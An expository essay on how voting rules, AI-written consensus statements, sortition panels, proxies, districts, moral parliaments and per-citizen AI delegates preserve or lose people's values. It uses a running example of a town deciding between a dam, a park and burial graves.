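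Tessler's team tested the machine in April and May 2023 with a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, 2026). Participants rated its statements above those of human mediators (*Habermolt*, 2026), but the preference was modest. More than 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements, where 50 per cent would have meant no preference (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026). Even if participants had rated the two equally, the result would matter in practice because the machine can serve far more groups than trained mediators can.

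*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines the "common ground" the machine looks for as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation but may not deeply believe. Bo might accept "the town should treat the burial ground with respect" in this sense. The council could start negotiating from that sentence, but it would be a poor record of what Bo values.

### Protecting minorities from the voting rule

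The machine chooses among its drafts with the Schulze rule, which always elects a statement that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one. Chooi and colleagues object that this lets a slight majority override everyone else. For example, a model could write 99 neutral summaries that people regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting summary to the neutral ones, it wins, because the Schulze rule is unaffected by the number of identical copies.

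Under one proposed standard, the proportional veto core, a statement is acceptable if no group of voters can block it. A group making up 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer slightly more than 70 per cent of the possible statements to that one. In general, a group T out of n voters can block a statement if the alternatives that all its members prefer make up a share of the possible statements greater than 1 − |T|/n + ε, where ε is a small allowance for error.

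To find one, the software generates a set of statements, then repeatedly picks a voter at random and deletes that voter's least favourite remaining statement until only one is left. The number of statements needed depends on ε and on how certain the council wants to be, but not on the town's population.

This veto gives Bo a limited power that agree/disagree votes did not. If he is one of five residents, he can block roughly the fifth of the statements he likes least. If two fifths of the statements allow building on the graves, one of those could still win. Whoever decides how the model generates statements therefore also decides which outcomes a veto can prevent, and Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find this choice broadly acceptable.

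They compared methods on voters that a language model simulated from descriptions of fictional Americans. For each result they calculated the smallest ε at which no group could block it, so a lower ε is better. The table gives the average ε for abortion.

| How the statement was chosen | All voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| A veto rule applied to 20 voters and 20 statements | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
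| A model wrote it, knowing only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| A model wrote it from 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| A model wrote it from those statements and the voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| A model wrote it from descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random choice among existing statements | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

Model-written statements did well for a mixed population, but for conservative voters three of the four methods did worse than choosing a statement at random. A value of 0.28 could mean, for example, that 80 per cent of the voters preferred the same 48 per cent of the existing statements. Chooi and colleagues had expected the weaker results for conservatives, because developers train models to suit the general population. The gap was smaller on other topics, and real conservatives might react differently from simulated ones.

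Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, address the problem while the model is still writing. Their method searches possible continuations of the text for a statement that suits the least satisfied person. By their measure, the least satisfied person did better with this method than with the Habermas Machine.

### Scores inside the model

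All these systems accept free text, but none of them aggregates it directly. They first turn it into something that can be compared.

| System | What people submit | What the software compares |
|---|---|---|
| Generative social choice | Written answers and ratings of sample statements | Predicted ratings from 0 to 6 |
| Habermas Machine | An opinion, a ranking of four drafts, and a critique | Predicted rankings of 16 drafts, then people's own rankings of four |
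| Grouping by text embeddings | Comments | Distances between lists of numbers |

The common format still exists, but inside the model, where participants can't see it. The generative query even needs a fairly demanding format, because finding the 20th-highest rating means ranking Ana's 5 above Eli's 4. Arrow's framework left out this kind of comparison between people.

To group participants, Fish and colleagues in effect had GPT-4o fill in a 50-question survey on behalf of each one, without showing participants the questions. GPT-4o was bad at picking out 20 like-minded people directly, so the researchers had it summarise each participant's answers, drew 50 points at random from all the summaries, and had the model rate how far each participant agreed with each point. Other software then grouped people by these ratings.

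People whose letters produce the same scores count the same, whatever they wrote, just as people who cast identical ballots do. Fish and colleagues, for example, used the model's average prediction as a person's score. If the model predicts that Carla is equally likely to rate a statement 0 or 6, her score is 3, the same as someone who would certainly answer "well" (3). The score therefore doesn't distinguish the model's uncertainty about a person from that person's moderate opinion.

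Machine reading can also make the opposite mistake and give different scores to two people with the same values because they write very differently. Voters who fill in a ballot correctly don't face that risk. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines the many design choices behind such systems. Participants can hardly inspect the step from text to scores.

Even so, the hidden format can be far more expressive than a ballot paper. The software can predict a person's rating of any statement, including ones nobody has written yet. From Eli's letter, it should predict a low score for the dam alone and a high score for the dam with rehousing. A plan to move the dam away from the graves should please Bo but not a neighbour who finds dams ugly. Reasons and conditions that a single cross would leave out can therefore affect the result. But the software still turns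 an absolute prohibition into a low score and assigns a number even to someone who rejects the scale.

### Similar words, opposite opinions

Many systems compare comments using text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which is its position in a space where similar texts are close together. Researchers would like the same person to endorse texts that are close together. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested whether this is the case.

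One comment in the paper argues that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses its meaning. A standard model gave the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original, but gave a paraphrase of the original only 0.82.

Blair and colleagues tested four common embedding models on 11 datasets from real consultations, with 1,462 participants. Each test compared something a participant had written with two statements that the participant had rated differently. The models placed the preferred statement closer to the participant's text in 58 to 65 per cent of cases. The researchers then used GPT-4o to create 875 harder cases, each pairing a comment whose meaning had been reversed with one that had been reworded. The models chose correctly in 6 to 48 per cent of these, while guessing would have got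 50 per cent right.

Their explanation is that the measure combines similarity of opinion with similarity of topic, wording and style. In ordinary comments, people who agree often use the same words, so the second kind of similarity makes the measure look better than it is. The measure is especially likely to misjudge a prohibition like Bo's, because its meaning can depend on the word "never".

Retraining a model on artificial cases like these improved its results. Where participants had also voted on statements about the same topic, using their votes to pick out the relevant part of the embedding worked even better, so the best method for reading people's text still relied on a conventional ballot.

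These cases are deliberately difficult, and the predicted ratings in the abortion trial came from a full language model that was given much more text. But the result affects some of the evidence for the Habermas Machine. Tessler's team found that minority opinions noticeably influenced the winning statements. They measured this by how closely a statement's embedding resembled a mixture of the members' opinions. If their embedding model responded to wording as well as stance, a statement could appear to include a minority's view by using the minority's vocabulary.

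### Summaries of thousands of opinions

Officials may want only a readable summary of what people wrote, but a summary can also exclude minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions. Five language models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own views and rated a summary on how well it represented them, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was fit for use in policy.

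The researchers then tested 18 models and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The order in which a model read the opinions also affected its summary. This is a serious failing because an official may read only the summary, and nobody can tell from it what is missing.

The finding rests partly on another model's scores. The 4,500 people didn't rate the summaries from all 18 models, so the researchers trained a small model on their ratings and used it as the judge. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's own, at about 0.48, but general-purpose language models did worse, never getting above 0.4 on any measure.

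Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to clash with the good predictions in the abortion trial. In that trial, GPT-4o had several written answers and four earlier ratings from each person, and it predicted reactions to statements that took clear positions. The judges of summaries had only one opinion from each person, and people may react less predictably to a summary that covers every side. A town that collected one short letter from each resident would be closer to the summary task.

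### Checking predictions against people

Fish and colleagues have a good reply to the worry about hidden scores. A predicted rating is a claim about what someone would say, so researchers can check it by asking that person. Few other steps in a consultation are as easy to test. The figures in their paper come from a 2024 model, and newer models probably predict better.

The average error can still hide much larger errors for some people. If the model were off by 0.7 points for 90 people and by 3 points for the other ten, the average would also be 0.93. Those ten could all belong to a group whose views the model had rarely encountered. Fish and colleagues agree that researchers must study bias against groups and viewpoints before anyone uses the process for important decisions. A council would need to publish the errors for each group as well as the average.

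It also matters whether people or a model judge the results. To show that the model could write good statements, Fish and colleagues compared its text with statements participants had written. Participants were predicted to prefer the model's text 74.5 per cent of the time. Boehmer and colleagues likewise used a separate, more expensive language model query to measure users' satisfaction. Only the second survey in the abortion trial measured how people felt about the final slate.

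For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the machine's slate alongside statements written by other participants, and the town would adopt the slate only if none of those statements exposed a failure of representation. The town would then do no worse than with an ordinary vote on people's own statements, even if the model had been badly wrong. This is probably the best safeguard available, but it brings back a visible common format, because people who started by writing freely would finish by filling in a ballot.

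### Who has spoken?

Some objections would remain even if a model could predict each resident's vote perfectly. The council could then skip the election and announce the result, but most people would feel that it had taken something from them. One reason citizens vote is to take part in governing themselves, and a decision has authority partly because they made it. On this view, a statement can describe Ana's opinion exactly without being something she has said.

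*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a related objection from the scholar Volpe. Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may undermine the freedom to argue, which his theory was meant to protect.

These objections are weaker where people keep control of the text. Human mediators and officials have always drafted statements for groups to approve, and members of a Habermas Machine group can criticise the draft and rank the alternatives. But in the abortion trial, the 100 people whose answers produced the slate never saw it, so they had no chance to object. Other people rated it, which was a sensible way to test whether it represented the wider population.

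Some people may not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the model will have no text from them, and the result will make the town seem more favourable to AI than it is.

Giving people more chances to read, correct and reject what a machine writes would answer much of this, but it would take more of their time. *Habermolt* points out that software can combine thousands of opinions quickly, while participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

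## What do a few delegates lose that direct voting keeps?

Most residents won't keep coming back to read and correct drafts, so towns usually let a few delegates decide for the rest. Compared with a direct vote, fewer people decide, they may be free to depart from what residents told them, and they often vote in a different format from the one residents would have used. These changes cause different losses, and the small number of delegates matters less than one might expect.

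### Instructions and judgment

Suppose the riverside families send Farah to the council with instructions to vote against the dam. At the meeting, an engineer proposes a smaller dam that would flood no homes. Farah can vote against it, following instructions the families gave before they had heard of it, or vote for it because she thinks they would like it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a long dispute over whether a representative should be a "delegate" in the narrow sense, who follows her constituents' expressed preferences, or a "trustee", who follows her own judgment. Edmund Burke, an eighteenth-century British politician, sided with the trustees. He held that Parliament was the assembly of one nation with one interest, so the member for Bristol was not Bristol's ambassador. *The Concept of Representation*, by the political theorist Hanna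 Pitkin (1967), observes that an interest, for Burke, was objective and need not belong to anyone in particular. A trustee of this kind could serve the town's interest without asking Ana or Bo what they valued.

Pitkin describes several positions between strict mandate and complete independence. A representative might have to consult her constituents before doing anything new, or she might do what she thinks they would want until they tell her otherwise. Simply copying them would not be enough. If a man who is bad with numbers sends someone to a financial meeting in his place, he wants her to understand it better than he would have.

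Pitkin concludes that representatives need freedom to act and that constituents need to be able to judge them, partly by the reasons they give for going against constituents' wishes. According to the encyclopedia entry, her account relies on people's objective interests, but she never adequately explains how to identify them.

A delegate with strict instructions can preserve only those of the families' values that the instructions contain. If Farah may use her judgment, she can preserve more or less than strict instructions would, depending on how well she understands the families.

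### Three issues and two candidates

Even a delegate who keeps every promise can lead a town to decisions that most residents oppose. Suppose five voters face three issues, each with two possible answers, X and Y. One candidate promises X on everything and the other promises Y on everything. The voters have separable preferences, care equally about all three issues, and vote for the candidate who agrees with them on more issues.

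| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | X | Y | All-X candidate |
| Second | X | Y | X | All-X candidate |
| Third | Y | X | X | All-X candidate |
| Fourth | Y | Y | Y | All-Y candidate |
| Fifth | Y | Y | Y | All-Y candidate |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | All-X candidate |

The all-X candidate wins by 3 to 2, although a majority prefers Y on every issue. The first three voters each disagree with the winner on one issue, and the other two each disagree on all three issues, which makes nine disagreements in total. If the town had voted on each issue separately, there would have been only six.

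The loss comes from the format, not from having too few delegates, because each voter had to express three opinions through one choice between two bundles. If the town had elected a separate delegate for each issue, all three would have been Y supporters. Even letting one of the five voters, drawn at random, decide everything would have done better, with an average of 7.2 disagreements. Letting three randomly drawn voters settle each issue by majority would have averaged 6.9.

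When preferences are not separable, bundles can help instead, as they would have when the town could afford only two of the three projects.

### Panels drawn by lot

Choosing delegates at random is an old idea called sortition. Recent citizens' assemblies on climate change in Belgium, France and the United Kingdom used it.

In *Representative Committees of Peers*, Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020) study how closely a random panel can match the decisions of the whole population on a series of yes-or-no issues, when people have separable preferences. They count the issues decided against each voter's wishes and add up these counts across all voters. Majority voting by the whole population on each issue gives the lowest possible total. The panel also decides each issue by majority, and they compare its expected total with that minimum, in the worst case over all possible preferences.

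Suppose 99 of 100 residents want the library open on Sundays and one does not. A vote would disappoint one person. If the town lets a random resident decide, there is a 99 per cent chance of disappointing one person and a 1 per cent chance of disappointing 99, so the expected number of disappointed residents is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98. This is almost twice the number under a vote, and the ratio gets closer to 2 as the town grows.

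For three random residents, the worst ratio is only 1.316. In a large town, it occurs when about 23 per cent of residents are in the minority, which gives the panel a 13 per cent chance of siding with them. For a panel of 101, the worst ratio is at most about 1.04. Meir and colleagues show that, for any number of residents and issues, the excess over 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/√k for a panel of k members, so a panel has to be four times as large to halve it.

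The results are this good because the panel is most likely to err when the population is almost evenly divided, and those errors do little harm. If 51 residents want a library and 49 do not, rejecting it disappoints only two more people than building it would.

The panel doesn't need to know the issues in advance, either. Its members can form opinions as questions arise, as the rest of the population would. Meir and colleagues also consider rules that pick members by how often people agree with one another. With no limit on the number of issues, none of the rules they compare has a better worst-case guarantee than a random panel.

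### More options, and how the panel decides

*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) extends these results to choices among many options. It measures how badly an option suits a person by their distance from it, as in the earlier example of library sites. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. The distortion here compares the whole population's expected total distance under the panel's choice with the lowest total possible.

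In one of their examples, three options have total distances of 101, 39 and 49 from ten people. A random panel of two picks the worst of these 38 per cent of the time, and the expected cost is 1.66 times the minimum. But larger panels improve quickly. To keep the expected cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, the town needs a panel whose size is proportional to at most

ln(m/ε) / ε²

where m is the number of options. If ε is 0.1, going from ten options to 1,000 only doubles this figure, and the size of the town doesn't enter into it. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no other way of selecting panels could do substantially better.

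A panel chosen without any randomness can pick an option whose total distance from residents is almost five times that of the best option. Suppose a town of 1,000 always uses the same ten panel members, and everyone in town is equally far from everyone else. The members are at a distance of just under 3 from option a and 3 from option b. The other 990 residents are at a distance of almost 5 from a and 1 from b. The panel chooses a because it is slightly closer to the members, but its total distance from all residents is nearly 4,980, compared with 1,020 for b. If everyone has an equal chance of a seat, the expected ratio of the chosen option's total distance to the best option's is always below 3, even with an unlimited number of options.

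Unlike ordinary voters, the panel in this model can compare how bad each option would be for its members. If members only submit rankings, the best deterministic rule gives a panel of this size a guarantee of about 3, roughly the same as when the whole population submits rankings. So a few dozen people who can discuss how strongly they feel might do better than a whole town that only ranks the options. This assumes that they describe their feelings accurately, and they may have reasons not to.

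These are also averages over all the panels the town might draw. A random draw can produce a very unrepresentative panel, and the ratio for the worst one can grow in proportion to the population. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore recommend a method called Fair Greedy Capture, which gives everyone the same chance of selection but ensures that every large enough group of similar people has members on the panel. This puts a fixed limit on how badly any panel can do. In their tests on real data, it also did consistently better than simple random selection.

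### Values that few people hold

A panel can make the same decision as the whole town and still leave out some of the town's values. Suppose 60 per cent of residents want the park and 40 per cent want the dam. Among them, 1 per cent of residents know from family history that there are unmarked graves along the river and think nobody should dig there. A random panel of 51 has about a 93 per cent chance of agreeing with the majority, but it also has a 60 per cent chance of including nobody who knows about the graves. The town would need a panel of about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person who does.

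None of this affects the distortion, which measures only the cost of the decision. Meir and colleagues say that representing minorities is not one of their goals, because the committee is just a step towards a decision that applies to everybody. This is reasonable within their model, since the 1 per cent would also be outvoted in a direct vote, and their absence from the panel rarely changes the result.

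But the model takes people's preferences as fixed. In a real discussion, one person who mentions the graves could change forty other people's minds, and with them the majority's opinion of the park. An open call for statements lets that person speak, even if her statement later falls below a cut-off, whereas a random panel lets her speak only if the town draws her. Fair Greedy Capture would not solve this, because 1 per cent of the population is too small a group to claim one of 51 seats. Giving every resident a delegate, perhaps a piece of software, would solve the shortage of seats but would not ensure that anyone listened.

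Delegates could also be chosen for what they would say instead of how many people they resemble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer to represent "discourses", meaning shared sets of categories, assumptions and judgments. Such a panel could reserve a seat for the view that the dead have claims on the living, however few residents hold it. But someone would have to list the discourses and could leave one out. The encyclopedia entry also counts opinions and interests that nobody voices as a component of representation, alongside the representative and the people represented.

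### Choosing a proxy

Proxy voting lets people who don't want to vote give their vote to someone who will. Each resident can pick a person who thinks as she does, which seems to avoid the arbitrariness of a lottery, but whether it works depends on how opinions vary.

*Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) examines a system in which a random sample of people vote and everyone else gives their vote to the active voter whose opinion is nearest their own. Suppose opinions lie on a line, such as how much to save for a pension, and the group adopts the median. Proxy voting then always selects the active voter closest to the median of the whole population, so it can never do worse than an unweighted vote among the active voters. If opinions are distributed symmetrically, the expected squared error with n active voters falls roughly as 1/n² instead of 1/n.

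If the group adopts the average instead, proxies usually help but can do harm. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the true average is ½, and the active voters stand at ¼, ¼ and 1. Their unweighted average is also ½. With proxies, the two at ¼ together represent five eighths of the population and the one at 1 represents three eighths, which moves the average to 17/32.

Proxy voting concentrates power when there is a long list of yes-or-no issues. Cohensius and colleagues suppose that each person disagrees with the majority at some personal rate, independently on each issue. For anyone who agrees with the majority more often than not, the nearest active voter is then almost always the one who agrees with the majority most. That person collects most of the votes and decides every issue. Cohensius and colleagues call this a "dictatorship of the best expert", although in their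 model the expert may simply be the most conventional active voter.

Such a dictator can do better than an unweighted vote among the active voters. Suppose people's rates of disagreement are spread evenly between 0 and two thirds. With five active voters, the dictator departs from the majority on 11 per cent of issues on average, compared with 21 per cent for the unweighted vote. With 101 active voters, the figures are about 0.7 per cent for the dictator and well under 0.1 per cent for the unweighted vote. Proxies help most when very few people take part or when opinions are noisy. Meir and colleagues also find that weighting committee members by their number of followers brings the result closer to the best one when there are few issues, but makes it worse when there are many.

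Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2020), in *Representative Proxy Voting*, ask instead how many proxies a town would need for everyone to have one nearby. If all the options lie on a line of length 1, then 15 well-placed proxies are always enough to ensure that each resident's favourite option is within 0.1 of her proxy's favourite. The organisers can place them without knowing where any resident is. But spacing the proxies equally may not work, because residents on either side of a wide gap between two options may end up with the same proxy.

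A town needs far more proxies when residents' opinions don't lie on a line. Ten yes-or-no issues have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Each proxy can represent only 11 of these sets with at most one disagreement, her own and the ten that differ from it on a single issue. The town would therefore need at least 94 proxies to give every resident one who disagreed with her on no more than one issue, and with 20 issues it would need nearly 50,000. With only two proxies, as in the contest between the all-X and all-Y candidates, a resident's vote can easily support the side she opposes on an issue she cares about.

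### Districts that change the result

Many democracies divide voters into districts and let each district's representative vote for it, which adds another way to lose information. Suppose five of nine residents prefer the dam, four prefer the park, and they are divided into three districts of three. If two districts each have one dam supporter and the third has three, the park wins two districts to one. If two districts each have two dam supporters and the third has one, the dam wins two to one. Drawing the boundaries to get a particular result is called gerrymandering.

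Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asks whether a better rule could prevent this. The rule first combines the residents' rankings within each district into one district ranking. It then combines the district rankings, counting each one as many times as the district has residents. Mori's requirements are:

- **Representative consistency:** the final ranking does not depend on where the boundaries run.
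- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the final ranking.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter who submitted which ranking.
- **Neutrality:** the rule itself doesn't favour any option.

If there are at least four options and the rule must work for groups of any finite size, no rule meets all four requirements. With three options or fewer, only two closely related rules do, and neither is much use for making decisions. When there are just two options, both declare a tie unless everyone prefers the same one.

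This problem arises under the Borda rule. Suppose one resident puts the park first and is indifferent among the rest, another is indifferent among all the options, and a third puts the dam first and is indifferent among the rest. In a single count, the park and the dam tie. If the first two residents share a district, their combined ranking puts the park first. The second stage counts this ranking twice, so the indifferent resident's vote becomes a vote for the park, and the park wins.

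Collecting more detailed preferences does not remove the problem. Mori proves a similar result for cardinal preferences whose strengths cannot be compared between people, and it needs only three options. Suppose a rule stretches everyone's preferences to the same range before adding them. If one person in a district cares and another is indifferent, the rule will count the district's preference at full strength for both of them.

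The theorem does not rule out every use of delegates. The problem arises because each district has to report a single ranking, as if it were one voter, which hides how divided it was. If each delegate reported the district's Borda points instead, the council could add them up and get the same result under any boundaries. But those delegates would only be passing on totals, so the town might as well hold a direct vote.

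### A parliament of moral theories

Delegates can also stand for theories instead of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this in a 2009 blog post, as part of an approach to moral uncertainty he was developing with Toby Ord. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and she does what they decide.

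Bargaining allows delegates for an unlikely theory to prevail on the issues that matter most under that theory. Bostrom imagines somebody with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the sum of everyone's happiness. The delegates in her parliament might agree that she should live mostly selfishly but donate some of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

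Under ordinary majority rule, though, the egoists would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. The parliament actually always takes the option with the most votes, so a less popular option can't win by chance.

Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this version, which they call proportional chances voting, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose the councillor has credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another, and the theories rate three options as follows.

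| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 5 |

Under majority voting, the first theory's delegates would choose A and ignore everyone else. A lottery between A and B has an expected value of 6 on the first theory and 4 on the second. C is better than the lottery on both theories, so if the delegates expect the lottery, they all have a reason to vote for C.

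The delegates reach this compromise without an exchange rate between the theories. The credence-weighted sum selects C only if a point on the second theory's scale is worth between 0.9 and 2.1 points on the first's, and otherwise selects A or B. Newberry and Ord think this makes the sum too prone to extreme options. A theory doesn't get more delegates for assigning higher stakes, which also limits the influence of unlikely theories with enormous stakes.

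The parliament also avoids an odd result of following one's favourite theory. Suppose someone has 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent, so egoism is her favourite single theory. In the parliament, the 90 utilitarian delegates can vote together whenever they agree.

Predicting what the delegates would agree on is harder. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry.

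| Delegates | View | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Only human welfare counts | Pork pie |
| 30 | The welfare of vertebrates counts, but that of clams is negligible | Linguine |
| 10 | The welfare of all animals counts | Curry |
| 20 | Eating pork is always wrong | Linguine or curry |

Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it. But the 40 human-welfare delegates prefer the linguine to the curry, and another 50 permit the linguine. These 90 could easily settle on it unless the remaining ten had something valuable to offer them. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example lacks the detail needed for a formal verdict.

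Bargaining also brings back some of the format's problems. To decide whether to accept C, a delegate has to compare a guaranteed compromise with a lottery, and a theory that only ranks A above C and C above B doesn't imply an answer. A delegate who represents an absolute prohibition might also think it wrong to support a forbidden act in exchange for votes on something else.

Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament can produce majority cycles when it considers options in pairs. It can also make a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. The remedy is for the parliament to consider many decisions together. In Tarsney's example of Alice's three decisions, delegates who could see all of them at once would trade votes and get 10 units for every theory instead of 2. But the more decisions the parliament takes together, the harder it is to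 work out what it would do. If it settled all of a person's future choices in one session, it would avoid these problems completely, but predicting its decisions would be so hard that it would be useless as a guide.

### Choosing from a list of worldviews

The *Moral Parliament Tool*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, turns the idea into software for donors. The organisation wrote a list of worldviews and described each with numbers from 0 to 1 under five headings: who matters, whether it matters when they live, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, what makes a life or society good, and how much risk to take. The user fills a parliament with delegates for these worldviews and chooses a voting or bargaining rule. The software then divides a budget among up to 19 imaginary charitable projects.

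A worldview's score for a project depends on the size of the project's effects and on how much of the benefit goes to things the worldview values. Suppose a project could do 100 units of good, 90 for humans and 10 for birds and other animals. If we consider only who matters, a worldview that values humans at 1 and animals at 0 scores the project at 90, while one that values humans at 1 and animals at 0.5 scores it at 95.

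Rethink Priorities tried the tool on a parliament based on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. They compared nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Decision rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Follow the most credible worldview | Preventing catastrophes |
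| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes |
| Bargaining between worldviews | Several causes, with the widest spread |

The delegates were the same each time, so the differences come from the rules. A donor who has worked out her moral credences still needs to choose a rule before she knows where to give.

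The tool's descriptions may leave out some of her values. Its Kantian gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, cares about justice but not about pleasure, and avoids risk. This describes somebody who wants as much justice as possible, which may not be what a Kantian who thinks some acts are forbidden wants. Rethink Priorities admits that some worldviews may not suit this format, and that deontologists in particular might focus on what is permissible and behave differently in a parliament. The team also spent many hours discussing which numbers to use and found it difficult to agree, because several sets of numbers could plausibly represent the same worldview.

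Describing a person as a mixture of worldviews also loses the difference between valuing two things and being unsure which one matters. Suppose one donor is certain that welfare and justice matter equally, and another is certain that only one of them matters but doesn't know which. Both might end up with ten delegates for each. If a philosopher proved that justice matters, the second donor should dismiss her welfare delegates, while the first should change nothing. The tool lets donors create a worldview that values both, which would describe the first donor better, but she would have to realise that she needed one. No combination of settings could express a condition like Eli's.

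Some people may also find it hard to say how much they believe each worldview. *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, a funding request from Rethink Priorities, acknowledges that some donors may not know the moral principles involved or how to state their credences, and proposes a short quiz instead. The quiz would make the tool easier to use, but donors would then depend on it to identify their worldviews from a few answers.

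### What delegates can do that a ballot cannot

Despite these losses, a good delegate can preserve things that a vote or a written statement would lose. Bo's statement that the town must never build on graves doesn't settle whether the town may move them at the descendants' request. A delegate who knew why Bo cared about the graves could make a sensible guess, or telephone him. The same is true of Farah and the smaller dam. A ballot lists only the options its designers thought of, and once people have voted, the council can't use the ballots to find out what they think of a new one.

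Delegates can also invent options and trade across issues. If the riverside families care most about staying in their homes and another group cares most about a new school, their delegates can support each other on both. Residents who vote privately on each issue cannot make this bargain or trust the others to keep it. But a bargain between delegates still has to serve the people who are absent. A deal in which two delegates trade away a third group's burial ground is not a compromise, and that group may not have a delegate in the room.

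Constituents can find such mistakes more easily when a delegate explains her vote. If Farah votes for the smaller dam, she can explain that she thought the families objected to losing their homes rather than to dams. They can then tell her that they also cared about the fish. The families need a record of what they originally told her so they can compare it with what she did. A town that uses delegates therefore has a good reason to keep residents' own statements and publish them next to the delegates' explanations.

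Ireland combined a small panel with a national vote. Caragiannis and colleagues recount that the country held a referendum after a citizens' assembly discussed abortion, and later made abortion legal. The assembly's members could question experts and consider a range of possible laws, while the rest of the country could only vote yes or no.

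## Does an AI delegate for each person keep more detail?

Software could give every resident a delegate, so the riverside families would no longer have to share Farah. César Hidalgo proposed this in 2018 under the name "augmented democracy". Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, imagines each citizen training an AI agent on their political views and moral intuitions. The agent would read and vote on every bill, and its owner could step in at any time. Citizens would no longer have to choose between bundles of promises. Lavi worries most that only powerful people could set up such a system, and they would have to give up power to do it.

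An agent with one client doesn't have to average several people's wishes. But it can draw only on what its client has told it and on the underlying model's assumptions about people in general.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested those assumptions. In 2022, 267 Brazilian volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates. Language models trained on the choices of half the volunteers then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time. The models were usually more accurate than the rule that people always pick the proposal from their own side's candidate. They also did better than chance when both proposals came from the same candidate, where that rule makes no prediction. All the models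 predicted the choices of liberals and college graduates more accurately than those of other people.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a model given only such facts has to make the same prediction for any two people who share them, so telling those people apart requires input from them.

### An experiment with 746 people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built agents that begin with an interview. The team, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, preregistered its hypotheses and recruited 746 Americans. Each participant tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI policy priorities, in random order and on randomly chosen topics such as deepfakes or privacy.

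| Process | What the participant did | Who worked out the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Wrote messages to the group | The participant and four AI agents playing fictional people |
| Pluralistic agents | Answered an interview | The participant's agent and other AI agents |
| Single AI | Answered an interview | One model, using that interview and four with fictional people |

In the two discussions, a separate model drafted a budget after each round of messages.

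The interviewing agent asked the participant how to divide the money, then asked two follow-up questions. In the discussion, it was instructed not to attribute to her any view she hadn't expressed. It could change its position if somebody refuted her reasons, but only by saying what she might think, so it had some of the freedom that Pitkin wanted representatives to have. However, the discussion lasted three rounds and most messages were supposed to be 5 to 15 words long, so the agent had perhaps 45 words to convey the whole interview. That is enough to state a priority and one condition, but hardly enough to explain them.

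Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the fairness gap. The remaining difference in fairness was not statistically significant.

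The figure for satisfaction depends on which ratings are used. The 68 per cent matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, where agents scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 higher. When participants compared all three processes at the end, the advantages were 0.33 and 0.57, so agents closed 58 per cent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. In ratings made during the processes, agents closed only about 40 per cent of it.

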